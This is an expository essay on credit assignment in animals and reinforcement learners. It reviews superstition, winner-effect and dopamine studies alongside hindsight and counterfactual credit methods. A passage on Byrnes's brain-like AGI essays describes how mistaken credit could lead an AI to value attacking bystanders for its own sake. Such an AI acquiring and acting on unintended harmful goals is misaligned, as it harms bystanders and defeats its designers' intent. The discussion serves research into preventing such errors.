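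Two other experiments come close to testing incidental actions. In the first, a rat could shorten its wait for food from 90 seconds to as little as 30 by licking. Each rat had a *yoked* partner, which received food at the same moments but whose licks had no effect. The rats with control licked about four times as much as their partners. In the second, a rat had to lick 20 times and then wait 30 seconds for food. These rats ended at about 40 licks a minute, compared with 10 for their yoked partners, which hardly developed the habit.

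López-Tolsa and Pellón attribute the gap to contingency, though they also hold that closeness in time is enough for food to strengthen a behaviour. The results fit both views, because in the second experiment licks reliably came about 30 seconds before food for the rats with control, but only by chance for their partners. A rule that only counted pairings of licks and food would therefore also produce a gap. In either case, sharing the same rewards did not make an ineffective action nearly as common as an effective one.

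Killeen and Pellón's argument has not settled the matter. Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, calls the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". He explains behaviour by *induction*, in which events such as food prompt related activities, and by how activities and events correlate over longer periods. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2024), in *Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead, it just changed its name!*, acknowledge that the choice between reinforcement and induction remains open. For attacks, the two accounts make different predictions about timing.

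### Attacks when the food stops

Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966), in *Extinction-induced aggression*, taught pigeons to peck a key for food, then alternated periods when pecking produced food with periods when it did not. When the food stopped, the pigeons attacked another pigeon nearby, and some attacked a stuffed model. They attacked for longer if they had received more food beforehand, and for less time if more time had passed since they were last fed.

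The attacks came just after food. If accidental reward had caused them, they should have become most common just before food, where they would receive the most credit. Credit passes only to earlier actions, so only the next meal could strengthen an attack, and that meal was a long way off.

Azrin and colleagues also looked for superstitious reinforcement and found that it was not a factor. The birds attacked whether or not they had needed to peck for the food, and whether or not a signal marked the end of feeding. Seeing and hearing food did not lead to attacks unless the birds also ate it, and birds that were already full attacked less. Pigeons raised alone attacked too, so the behaviour did not depend on past competition with other birds. The researchers concluded that the change from food to no food is unpleasant and itself produces aggression.

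*The interrelation between pigeons' schedule-induced aggressive behavior and the recipients' counter-behavior* (Sakuma and Moriyama, 2019) reports that such studies most commonly find that attacks occur immediately after the reward ends and then decline. In its experiment, clear plastic shields separated two pigeons. The hungry bird earned ten helpings of food by pecking a key, then went five minutes without any, and repeated this cycle eight times per session. Pecks at the shield counted as attacks.

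A peck at the key earned nothing if it came within a second of a peck at the shield. This rule guards against the accident Skinner had in mind, an attack just before food. Three of the four hungry birds still pecked the shield more in these sessions than in sessions with no food. The fourth rarely pecked it in either kind of session. Part of the effect may have been social, because the target birds could peck back and their pecking rates often rose and fell with the attackers'.

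*Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients* measured how far back a reward's effect reached in two strains of rat. It reached back about one second in one strain and nearly four times as far in the other. If pigeons resemble the second strain, some attacks could have received credit despite the one-second rule. But an attack at the start of a five-minute wait could not have, even if the effect reached ten times further back than it did in either strain.

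*Control of the temporal location of schedule-induced attack in pigeons* tested timing more precisely. Its birds had to peck for food either 25 times or between 115 and 150 times, depending on the bird. When a signal after each meal showed which requirement came next, they attacked mainly when it was the long one. When the signal came only after the first 25 pecks had failed to produce food, the attacks moved to that point. When every meal required the long run of pecks, the birds attacked mainly after eating, since there was no chance of getting food after fewer pecks.

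In each case, the birds attacked when they learned that they faced a long wait for food. In a temporal-difference learner, the same event produces a negative error. If a short wait is worth 0.8, a long wait is worth 0.2, and the two are equally likely, the learner's estimate beforehand is 0.5, and the signal for a long wait produces an error of about −0.3. A standard algorithm would respond by lowering its value estimate for whatever preceded the signal. It has no built-in tendency to attack after a negative error, so nothing in the learning rule corresponds to the pigeons' attacks.

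The argument from timing is weaker when food comes often. With food every 15 seconds, an attack two seconds after a meal comes only 13 seconds before the next one, well within the 30-second delay over which the rats learned to lick. Attacking may also be rewarding in itself. Staddon and Simmelhag list attack and excessive drinking among the activities that feeding schedules can induce, and cite evidence that animals will work for the chance to do such things. A habit of attacking could then grow even if food never reinforced it.

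### Attacks that food can train

Food can still strengthen aggression when an animal must attack to get it. *Conditioned and unconditioned aggression in pigeons* (Reynolds, Catania and Skinner, 1963) is an early study of this. Sakuma and Moriyama list it among the few studies of how consequences affect pigeons' aggression, and note that these studies used food or electric shock as the consequence rather than the victim's reaction.

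*The differential effects of reinforcement and testosterone on aggressive responding in pigeons* (1973) took the lowest-ranking birds in their groups, rewarded some for attacking more dominant birds, and injected some with testosterone. The rewarded birds became markedly more aggressive, while those that received only the hormone did not. The rewarded birds assigned credit correctly, because their attacks did bring the reward.

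Such training shows that reward can strengthen attacks, so animals could in principle learn aggression by accident, but it does not show that an occasional chance pairing is enough. An experimenter could test this by training birds to attack a target for food, then leaving the target in place and delivering the same amount of food on a timer, regardless of what the birds do. If accidental pairings sustain attacks, the birds should keep attacking just before meals. Turning and wall-pecking did not last in Timberlake and Lucas's birds, which suggests that the attacks would also fade.

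### Adding free rewards

Replacing earned food with free food is one way to remove an action's effect. *Contingency degradation* is a more selective way, which keeps the action's own rewards and adds free ones. Suppose a thirsty rat gets water in 5% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and never in the others. If it presses in 500 of 1,000 seconds, it gets water about 25 times. The experimenter then also gives water in 5% of the seconds without a press. The rat still gets water about 25 times when it presses, but now also gets it about 25 times when it doesn't, so the contingency has fallen from 5 percentage points to zero.

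In 1980, Lynn Hammond found that rats pressed much less once water was equally likely without a press. A learner that only counted how often water followed a press would have noticed no change. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson (1998) made the test stricter by training rats to perform two actions for two different foods, then also giving them one of the foods without requiring either action. The rats mainly reduced the action that had earned that food, whereas general fullness or time spent eating should have reduced both actions about equally.

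Animals can reliably repeat responses that do not raise the chance of food, so a letter in APS Observer's *Letter/Observer Forum* goes too far in arguing that they don't. Staddon and Simmelhag's birds pecked the wall when food was free at least as often as other birds pecked a key to get food. Timberlake and Lucas also cite earlier work in which pigeons kept pecking a key after food stopped depending on it, and suggest that long training may have entrenched the habit. Animals seem best at detecting that food does not depend on an action when the action is arbitrary, such as pressing a lever, and worst when it is something they naturally do around food.

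Simple algorithms respond to degradation less than Hammond's rats did. Once pressing no longer affects reward, REINFORCE on average leaves the pressing rate unchanged, and an exploring Q-learner's preference depends on chance. Neither would reliably stop pressing without a further change, such as a small penalty for each press.

Sensitivity to free rewards therefore gives animals some protection against learning incidental aggression, and these algorithms lack that protection. If a monkey wins just as often on days when it doesn't attack bystanders, its wins on those days act like free rewards. This extrapolates from food and water to wins, which animals may not treat the same way.

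### Monkeys that saw an order where there was none

In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (2022), Jin and colleagues tested whether false learning can go beyond repeating a lucky action. Monkeys chose between two pictures at a time. One set of pictures had a hidden order, and choosing the higher-ranked picture earned a reward. The other set had no order, and rewards came at random.

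The monkeys learned the real order, but they also developed consistent preferences in the random set, as if those pictures had ranks too. These preferences carried over to pairs they had never practised. Simulated Q-learning agents also developed some consistent order from random rewards, the kind of lock-in that a greedy agent shows after a lucky win.

The researchers then made consistency a disadvantage by rewarding the less-chosen pictures more often. Under this rule the Q-learning agents lost their false order, but the monkeys kept theirs. Accidental rewards alone cannot explain why the monkeys' order persisted, because the rewards now favoured the opposite choices. Jin and colleagues suggest that the monkeys were looking for an underlying structure and imposed one on random events. In at least one respect, then, animals are more prone to false beliefs than the algorithm. An animal that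 ranked its rivals this way could misjudge an opponent it had never fought, though the experiment involved only pictures.

### When acting on a false link pays

Mistakes of this kind need not be a sign that evolution has built a bad learner. Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009), model an animal that must decide whether to treat one event as a cause of another. A rustle in the grass, for instance, may mean a predator or only the wind. Responding always costs something and helps only if the link is real. If *p* is the probability that it is real, *b* the benefit of responding when it is and *c* the cost, natural selection favours responding when

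*p* × *b* > *c*

If responding loses the animal 1 unit and has a 10% chance of gaining it 20, the animal gains 1 on average by responding every time, although 90% of its responses achieve nothing. An observer who watched only a few rustles would probably call the behaviour superstitious. The same arithmetic applies to aggression. If one intruder in ten is about to steal an animal's food, attacking all of them may be the best policy, even though most of the attacks will be unnecessary.

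Foster and Kokko also consider animals that cannot judge every pair of events separately. Selection can then favour responding to a link that is never real, because the animal lumps it together with one that sometimes is. The agent that met rivals and bystanders equally often faces the same problem if it cannot tell them apart. Suppose each attack harms it as much as losing 10 percentage points from its chance of winning, and only attacking a rival raises that chance, by 40 points. Attacking everyone then gains it 10 points per encounter on average, which is better than attacking nobody. If it could tell them apart, attacking only rivals would gain it 15.

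The model explains why such errors might persist under natural selection, but it does not explain how an individual animal comes to make them. It also does not justify every superstition, since an attack with any cost and no chance of helping fails the test unless the animal confuses it with a useful one.

### What carries over to learning algorithms

Skinner's pigeons are a natural comparison for an agent that repeats a useless action, and Bontrager and colleagues made that comparison for their banker game. The animal evidence supports it less well than Skinner's paper suggests, partly because animals and simple algorithms explore differently. An epsilon-greedy agent can try an attack just before a win as easily as at any other time. Staddon and Simmelhag found that a pigeon's behaviour was most varied early in the interval between feedings and most uniform just before food. By then the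 bird was usually doing something related to feeding, so an attack was unlikely to precede food by accident. Algorithms that explore at random are therefore more prone to such accidents than hungry pigeons are.

Delay weakens credit in both animals and reinforcement learners. A programmer chooses how fast an agent's eligibility trace fades and how long a step lasts, but how far back a reward can reinforce an animal's behaviour differs between strains and perhaps between behaviours. A long trace would give an agent's early attacks credit that they might never receive in a rat's brain.

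Animals and these algorithms differ more in extinction, when rewards stop. REINFORCE has no average tendency to abandon a habit, because every alternative is equally unrewarding. A greedy Q-learner will give up a habit that carries even a tiny penalty. Suppose hopping has an estimated value of 1, everything else is worth 0, each unrewarded hop carries a penalty of 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1. The agent switches to something else after 66 hops, when the estimate falls below zero. If food had been rarer, so that the estimate started at 0.05, it would switch after 38. Animals generally do the opposite and persist for longer when rewards were rare. Skinner's bird, fed only once a minute while it hopped continually, kept going for more than 10,000 hops.

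The largest difference is that pigeons peck and search when they expect food, and attack when food stops, without having learned these behaviours from accidental rewards. A simple agent with random starting weights has no such tendencies, so any aggression must come from its rewards, its experience, the way it learns, or chance. The pigeons' attacks are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learners will acquire incidental aggression. A language model is a less clear case because it learns patterns of behaviour from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. As with pigeons, its attacks after a setback could come from these earlier tendencies rather than from an attack that happened to precede a reward.

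## Is the winner effect a mistake in how brains assign credit?

In species from crickets to mice, an animal that has just won a fight tends to fight harder in the next one and is more likely to win it, even against an opponent it has never met. Biologists call this the *winner effect*. Winning seems to reinforce the aggression that came before it. In most fights that would not be a mistake, because the animal won by fighting. The fighting had a positive contingency with the win, unlike an attack on a bystander. The credit would be misplaced only if the fighting contributed nothing, for instance because the opponent would have retreated anyway.

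### What a win without a fight should do

The credit explanation is that winning is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the fighting that came before it. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa* (Young, Craven and colleagues, 2026) describes two other explanations. One is that a win raises the animal's estimate of its own fighting ability. The other is that winners give off a signal, such as a scent or a posture, that makes rivals less willing to fight them.

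Raising the estimate after a win can be sensible. Suppose half the males are strong and win 70% of their fights, and the rest are weak and win 30%. A male that doesn't know which kind it is should expect to win half the time. After one win, the chance that it is strong rises to 70%, and its chance of winning the next fight rises to 58%. It has a good reason to fight more readily, although its fighting skills have not changed.

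The explanations' predictions differ most clearly when a rival retreats before any fight. If reward strengthens the preceding fighting, such a win should raise aggression less than a fought one, because there was little fighting to strengthen. If the winner revises its estimate of its own strength, a retreat may raise that estimate as much as a victory in combat. A signal to rivals could follow either kind of win, but it should shorten fights by making rivals give up sooner.

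In *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine* (2011), Rillich and Stevenson tested this in male field crickets. They timed each fight and scored it from 0, when the crickets avoided each other, to 6, when they grappled and bit. In knockout tournaments with five minutes between rounds, first-round fights lasted about 6 seconds. By the third round, when both crickets had won twice, fights lasted about 11 seconds and nearly all reached grappling. The increase disappeared with 20 minutes between rounds, which can't be explained by the tournament selecting the most aggressive crickets.

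The researchers gave crickets wins without fights by twice pairing each one with a male that had already lost a fight and retreated as soon as they met. When two of these winners then met, they fought more fiercely than inexperienced crickets and for longer, about 10 seconds compared with 4.5. Other crickets fought twice without a winner because the researchers separated them after four seconds each time. These crickets later fought for about 11 seconds, though not significantly more fiercely than inexperienced ones.

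So two unopposed wins raised aggression about as much as two fought ones. The credit explanation is consistent with this if the reward strengthened the winner's first approach to its rival. The interrupted fights are harder to explain this way, because they lengthened later fights although nobody had won. The credit explanation would account for them only if fighting is rewarding in itself. The self-assessment explanation fits the unopposed wins but doesn't obviously predict the effect of the interrupted fights either. And if winners gave off a signal that deters rivals, fights between two winners should have become shorter, but they grew longer.

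Young and colleagues looked for such a signal in Madagascar hissing cockroaches. Males that had won, males that had met a rival without fighting, and untested males each faced an opponent 10% to 25% heavier. A previous win made no significant difference, and a male's behavior in the minute before the fight did not reliably predict the result. The study included only 33 fights and did not measure scent, so it is weak evidence against a signal.

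### Is the crickets' aggression learned at all?

The crickets' winner effect depends on octopamine, a chemical messenger that works in insects much as noradrenaline does in mammals. After Rillich and Stevenson injected a drug that blocks octopamine receptors, third-round fights lasted about 5 seconds, compared with 13.5 seconds in crickets given an injection without the drug. A dopamine blocker left the effect intact. This is weaker evidence against reward than it would be in a mammal, because insects seem to rely more on octopamine for the reward signals that dopamine carries in mammals. Activating a single octopamine neuron in a honeybee can replace sugar as the reward in a learning task. But octopamine in a cricket's blood also rises almost fivefold after a fight, whether the cricket wins or loses, so the drug experiment can't show whether the winner effect depends on reward or on general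 arousal.

Stevenson and Rillich (2012), in *The Decision to Fight or Flee*, note that the winner effect in crickets lasts less than 20 minutes, so it need not involve learning or memory. They also describe two other experiences that raise aggression through octopamine. A few minutes of tethered flight makes crickets fight two to three times longer than usual, and occupying a shelter makes previously beaten crickets aggressive again. They propose that flying, winning and owning a shelter are all rewarding in some way.

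This proposal involves reward, but it doesn't support the credit explanation. If reward strengthened whatever behavior came before it, flying should make a cricket fly more and a shelter should make it look for shelters. Neither should make it more aggressive, because neither involves fighting. A reward that raises aggression regardless of what the animal was doing beforehand is changing its motivation, and a temporary change in motivation doesn't require credit assignment. Such a change may well be the best explanation of the crickets' behavior.

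The crickets may still have made a different mistake. The rivals that retreated had already lost a fight and would probably have retreated from almost any opponent. If a cricket raised its estimate of its own strength as a result, it credited its strength with a retreat that the rival's earlier defeat had caused. In the wild, a rival's retreat is probably better evidence of a cricket's own strength than it was in this experiment.

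### Rats that returned to where they had won

Mammals provide better evidence that winning is rewarding. In *An appetite for aggressive behavior?* (2023), Börchers, Carl and colleagues let rats explore a two-compartment box and noted which compartment each rat liked less. On each of the next four days, the rat spent ten minutes in that compartment with an unfamiliar rat about 30% lighter, and ten minutes alone in the other. Afterwards, both males and females spent more time than before in the compartment where they had met the lighter rats.

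In a second group of rats, the researchers measured *dopamine turnover*, the ratio of dopamine's breakdown products to dopamine itself, in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Turnover was higher just after a win than after time in the empty compartment. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor abolished the preference. The rats received the drug only on the day of the final test, so this result shows that dopamine helps rats act on the preference but leaves open whether dopamine created it.

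These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of winning. The other compartment was empty, so the rats might have come back for company or novelty. They spent only about 7% or 8% of each meeting on aggression. An experimenter could test this by pairing the other compartment with a rat that the subject met but did not fight, or with an opponent that beat it.

Even if winning was the reward, the rats' aggression changed little. By the fourth day they attacked sooner, as the credit explanation predicts, but they didn't attack more often or spend more time being aggressive. They learned most clearly about the place, and they were right to, because the smaller rats appeared only there. The study supports one premise of the credit explanation, that winning can be rewarding, but provides little evidence about whether the reward strengthens the attacks.

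### Flies that lost and then won

If winning strengthens fighting, losing should weaken it, and in most species losers do become less aggressive. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* (Benelli, Desneux and colleagues, 2015) reports an exception in male olive fruit flies, which fight over the leaves where they court females. Flies that had won twice fought longer and more successfully against inexperienced males, and so did flies that had lost twice. A single defeat had no such effect.

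Neither reward for winning nor a higher estimate of one's own strength explains why losers improve. Benelli and colleagues suggest that flies gain useful information from a contest whatever its result. But flies whose earlier contests ended without physical contact also won more later, so the benefit can't come only from practice at fighting. As with the crickets' interrupted fights, simply having a contest seems to raise aggression.

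The researchers did not choose which flies would win or lose their first contests, so the groups might have differed from the start. But such a difference would more likely have made the losers weaker, and the researchers report a similar result in a related fly when they chose winners and losers at random. Defeat may also be a mild punishment in this species, because the flies do not injure each other. The study doesn't rule out the credit explanation in mammals, but it shows that fighting more after a win is poor evidence of credit for winning unless the losers fight less.

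### How brains bridge the delay

If a brain strengthens fighting after a win, it has to connect the reward with something that happened earlier. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) summarises the standard account of how this works. In this account, short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, much like the temporal-difference error. The dopamine then changes the strength of connections, called *synapses*, from the cortex to the striatum, a region that helps select actions.

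By the time the dopamine arrives, the neurons that produced the action may have stopped firing. One proposed solution is that recent activity leaves a temporary chemical mark at a synapse, which works like an eligibility trace. If the trace decays by a factor of e every second, for example, 37% of it remains one second after a bite, 5% after three seconds, and less than one part in 20,000 after ten. A trace like this could link the end of a fight to the rival's retreat, but it couldn't link an attack on a bystander to a win several minutes later. To bridge that longer delay, the brain would need intermediate events that had come to predict winning, as in temporal-difference learning.

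The trace solves only part of the problem, since many synapses are active at about the same time. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* (2022) points out that crediting all synapses with the same dopamine signal would make learning very inefficient, because cues, contexts and actions contribute differently to a reward.

### How credit settled on one movement

Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, observed this in freely moving mice. Each mouse wore a motion sensor, and software sorted its spontaneous behaviour into about 34 kinds of movement. The researchers chose one as the target, and whenever the mouse made that movement, a laser activated its dopamine neurons for about half a second. In control mice, the same light had no effect on these neurons.

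The target movement became more common after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first, so did movements that resembled it and movements that the mouse tended to make in the few seconds before it, but not movements that usually came after the stimulation. With more repetitions, many of the similar movements declined again and the target came to dominate. When the stimulation later came at random times, a learned target movement became less common.

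In the first stage, mice make the kind of error that could strengthen an incidental attack. A movement can gain credit because it happened shortly before the dopamine or because it resembles the movement that caused it. In the second stage, mice can correct much of this error, presumably because dopamine always followed the target movement but often didn't follow the others.

An incidental attack might be harder to correct than the useless movements, which took up time the mice could have used to trigger more dopamine, much as wasted shots took up time in the apple games. The laser also activates the neurons no matter how much the mouse expects it, whereas a natural dopamine response usually shrinks as the reward becomes predictable.

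In another experiment, the mice had to make two different movements in order, with any number of others in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned the sequence. Mice that naturally left a long gap between the two movements refined the second before the first. Slow learners tended to improve suddenly once their typical gap fell below two to four seconds, about as long as the proposed traces last. Credit can therefore reach earlier actions if the animal first changes its behaviour to bring them closer to the reward.

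### Credit for the wrong choice

Monkeys and people also give some credit for a reward to choices that did not earn it. Edward Thorndike described this *spread of effect* in 1933. Walton, Behrens and colleagues studied it in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (2010). Six macaques repeatedly chose among three pictures whose chances of reward changed. A reward made a monkey more likely to repeat the choice that had earned it and, to a smaller extent, other choices made shortly before or after.

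The researchers then removed part of the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a brain area just above the eyes, in three of the monkeys. These monkeys could still learn which picture was best at the start of a session. But they were much worse at linking a reward to the choice that had earned it, and credit still spread to neighbouring choices. If one of them had chosen picture A many times, then tried B and received a reward, it became more likely to go back to A, because it had credited its usual choice with the reward from B.

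Suppose a monkey like this usually attacks a bystander before a contest, but once refrains and wins. Part of the credit for that win would go to attacking. The same error could also discourage aggression. If the monkey usually refrains, but once attacks and wins, some of the credit would go to refraining.

In a simple model, half the credit for each win goes to the action just taken, and the other half is spread over recent actions in proportion to how common they were. In the bystander example, the agent attacks in 20% of a thousand episodes and wins 600 times. The first half of the credit gives attacking 60 units and refraining 240. The second half is also split 60 to 240, so attacking receives 20% of the total, the same as under accurate credit. Spreading credit therefore does not by itself give an incidental attack an advantage on average, but it does make a harmful attack harder to unlearn.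 If attacking lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 50%, it earns only 5 percentage points less credit per use than refraining, instead of 10.

*Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* (Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues, 2016) found that people make similar errors even when they know what causes a reward. Shapes drifted across a screen, and participants could pay a small cost to select one. Any reward they earned this way arrived exactly three seconds later. The computer also gave out free rewards at random, in a different colour, and the researchers told participants to ignore them.

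Participants mostly credited rewards, correctly, to the choice they had made three seconds earlier. But if a reward arrived within about a second and a half of choosing a shape, they became more likely to choose that shape again, even though they knew that choice couldn't have caused it. Participants with stronger activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex after earned rewards made fewer of these errors. Brain scans alone can't show that this activity prevented the errors, but the evidence from the injured macaques makes it plausible.

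Frequent free rewards also made people select more shapes of every kind, whereas Hammond's rats pressed a lever less when they got water without pressing. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the human result shows another way winning could increase aggression without the animal crediting aggression for the win. A run of wins might make an animal more active in general, and so make it attack more.

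### Looking forward or looking back

Neuroscientists disagree about what dopamine helps an animal learn. On the standard view, the animal learns how often a reward follows an event. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that the animal looks back from a reward and learns how often the event came before it. Their model, ANCCR, compares that frequency with what chance would produce, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the result into a prediction.

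The share of attacks that precede a win can differ greatly from the share of wins that follow an attack. In the bystander example, 60% of attacks precede a win, but only 20% of wins follow an attack. Each figure equals its baseline, since the agent wins 60% of all episodes and attacks in 20% of them. A learner that correctly compares either figure with its baseline would give the attack no credit.

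Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice in which the two theories made different predictions. In one, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. Their dopamine response to the sugar grew, whereas if dopamine signals surprise, it should have shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that setting. In another test, a sound stopped predicting sugar. The mice soon stopped licking when they heard it, but the sound still triggered dopamine long afterwards. The researchers concluded that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

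Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the forward view. They taught mice that an odour meant a 75% chance of water, then gave extra water at other times. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour announced it, licking hardly changed and the dopamine response fell less. The contingency between the first odour and water was the same in both cases, whether calculated forwards or backwards, so contingency alone could not explain the difference.

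Temporal-difference learning can explain it if the mouse also learns a value for the time between odours. Suppose the odour leads to a state worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.1. Without discounting, the odour produces an error of 0.6. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.3. If another odour always announces the extra water, waiting without that odour keeps a lower value. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on these experiments, concludes that they reaffirm dopamine's role as a prediction error.

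The other side has replied with new evidence. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that whether dopamine rises gradually before a reward depends on the time between trials, and argues that ANCCR explains this more simply. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two sounds were each followed by sugar half the time, then stopped rewarding the first sound. Some mice then heard only the first sound, while others also kept getting sugar after the second. When the first sound predicted sugar again, the mice that had gone without sugar relearned the link within a few trials. The others took as long as they had the first time, and 40% of them never relearned it.

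A backward-looking learner should behave this way. When no rewards arrive, it gets no new evidence about what comes before a reward, so its memory stays intact. Rewards that arrive without the first sound erase the link. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at the time of these rewards, the mice kept the memory. Rewards given more than two days after the mice had stopped responding also erased the memory, which is hard to reconcile with a rival theory that the situation during the unrewarded trials determines whether a memory survives.

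Two results from 2026 make the dispute harder to settle. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, so extra pairings in the same total time do not speed up learning. The paper derives this rule from backward learning and argues that standard temporal-difference models do not predict it. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* finds that when researchers add free rewards, animals' responses to a cue follow dopamine more closely than they follow the value the cue should have. Licking may therefore be a less direct measure of what a mouse has learned than both sides assumed.

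The theories suggest different ways to unlearn a false link between attacking and winning. On the backward view, losing after an attack might stop an animal from attacking, but the link would stay in memory and the attacks could return quickly with the next win. Winning without attacking would erase the link. On the simplest forward view, losing after attacks would directly lower the value of attacking. But these experiments used sounds and odours, and nobody has shown that the same holds for an animal's own attacks.

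Neither method would detect a hidden common cause, such as the earlier agent's armour. That agent had attacked in 40% of its wins but only 30% of all episodes, so looking back from wins is as misleading as looking forward. In ANCCR, "causal" means that one event precedes another more often than chance would predict, which is weaker than the interventional meaning that contingency requires.

### A brain-like AI that wants to win

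In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of online essays, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers what would happen if engineers built artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learned and made choices roughly as a brain does. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from experience and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. A brain-like AGI would build its own model of the world, and its drives would supply rewards. When things turned out better than it expected, credit assignment would raise the value of the concepts active in its thoughts at that moment, making later thoughts and plans that contained those concepts more attractive to it. Byrnes lists mistaken credit among the ways such a system could acquire goals its designers did not intend.

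Byrnes's account suggests how an AGI with a drive to win might come to value attacking for its own sake. Suppose the value of a thought is the sum of the values of its concepts, which all start at zero. If the system always attacks a bystander before a contest that it wins 60% of the time, "attack" and "contest" are always active together. If both learn at the same rate, each ends up with a value of about 0.3. Their sum matches the win rate, so on average no error remains to correct the split. The system would then find attacking attractive even when there was no contest.

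If the system had mastered the contest before it first attacked anyone, "contest" would already have a value of 0.6. The system would win no more often than expected, so "attack" would gain no value on average. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Leaving some bystanders alone would also help, because in those episodes the system would win more often than "contest" alone predicted. Over many episodes, the value of "contest" would rise to 0.6 and that of "attack" would fall to zero. Neither remedy would remove an attack that actually helped the system win.

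A learner that credits concepts could also make mistakes over much longer delays than a synaptic trace allows. If it was thinking about an earlier attack when it won, the attack could gain value even if it had happened hours before. A learner with a good model of the world might infer that the attack was irrelevant, but it would also have to use that knowledge when assigning credit. Jocham and colleagues' participants knew exactly how long an earned reward took to arrive, and they still gave some credit to choices that could not have earned it.

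## Can a learning rule credit only the actions that changed the outcome?

On average, policy-gradient methods don't reinforce an attack that had no effect on the outcome, but a single win can still make the attack more likely. A more precise rule would make an attack more likely only if it had helped, and would leave its probability unchanged after every win it didn't affect. Such a rule needs an estimate of what would have happened without the attack. The estimate can come from statistics of past episodes, information that emerges after the attack, replaying the game, or a trained model's prediction.

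### Comparing wins with usual behaviour

Most learners predict an outcome from an action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, do the reverse: their learner sees how an episode turned out and predicts which action the agent took. It then compares two probabilities. The policy's probability of attacking in the current situation is π. The *hindsight probability*, h, is the chance that the agent attacked, given the return it went on to receive. The credit for an attack is

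credit = (1 − π / h) × return

Suppose the agent attacks bystanders before the contest in 400 of 1,000 episodes and wins 600 of the 1,000 contests. If the attacks make no difference, they precede about 240 of the wins, so h is 40%, the same as π, and the credit is zero. If they precede 360 of the wins, h is 60%, and each attack before a win is credited with 1 − 0.4/0.6, or one third, of the reward.

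This works because, by Bayes' rule, h/π equals the chance of winning after an attack divided by the overall chance of winning. When attacks precede 360 of the wins, the agent wins 90% of the episodes with an attack and 40% of those without. Each win after an attack earns a credit of 1/3, and losses earn none because they bring no reward. The average credit per attack is therefore 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, which equals the attack's advantage, the 0.9 win rate after an attack minus the overall win rate of 0.6.

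An ordinary baseline gives an incidental attack the same average credit, but with more noise. With a baseline of 0.6, the attack gets 0.4 before a win and −0.6 before a loss, and these cancel only over many episodes. If π and h are exact, hindsight credit gives the attack zero every time, so luck no longer makes agents drift towards always attacking.

The learner has to estimate h, usually by training a network to predict the action. An estimate from 50 wins would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and an h of 47% instead of 40% gives each incidental attack before a win a credit of 0.15. The policy also keeps changing. If the attack rate has fallen to 30% but the estimate of h is still 40%, attacks get a credit of 0.25, which pushes the attack rate back up. Very small estimates are worse, because an estimated h of 1% for an action that the policy takes 40% of the time gives a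 credit of −39. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses the difficulties of estimating this ratio, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the original method had only worked on very simple problems with a table of states.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one conditioning on the return and the other on later states, and averaged the results over 100 runs. In one task, the agent's first choice determined whether the episode ended in a reward or a penalty, with random rewards unrelated to the choice in between. As those rewards became noisier, standard policy-gradient learning got worse, and the state version held up best. The return version did no better than the standard method, because the return included all the noise. In another task, two actions led to rewards averaging 1 and 2, with a standard deviation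 of 1.5. Both versions beat the standard method, but when the experimenters hid the resulting state, only the return version still helped. How well the method works therefore depends heavily on which later outcome it conditions on.

### When attacks and wins share a cause

Hindsight credit compares how often an agent attacks in its wins with how often it attacks overall, so attacks can earn credit without helping if something else makes them common among wins. The agent that chose whole plans attacked in 40% of its episodes, but 52% of its wins included an attack because its attacks tended to accompany good moves. The formula gives each attack in those wins a credit of 1 − 0.4/0.52, or 0.23, the same as if attacking had caused the difference.

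The false credit disappears if the learner evaluates plans with good moves separately from plans with bad moves. Among plans with good moves, 60% include an attack, as do 60% of the winning ones. Among plans with bad moves, both figures are 20%, so the credit for attacking is zero in both groups.

The same applies to the agent with armour, provided that the network estimating h also receives the armour as an input. If only the policy receives it, the learner compares an attack rate of 10% without armour with a hindsight probability of 40% over all wins, and so gives a credit of 0.75 to each attack that precedes a win without armour.

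### Taking luck into account afterwards

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) starts from the example of a football game. Alice plays badly with a group of strangers, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. Before the game, Alice could only have guessed that her team had a 50% chance of winning. A learning rule that compares the win with an ordinary baseline, based on that guess, finds it better than expected and reinforces Alice's mistakes. If the baseline includes Megan's skill, which Alice now knows, the win is expected and her mistakes get almost no credit.

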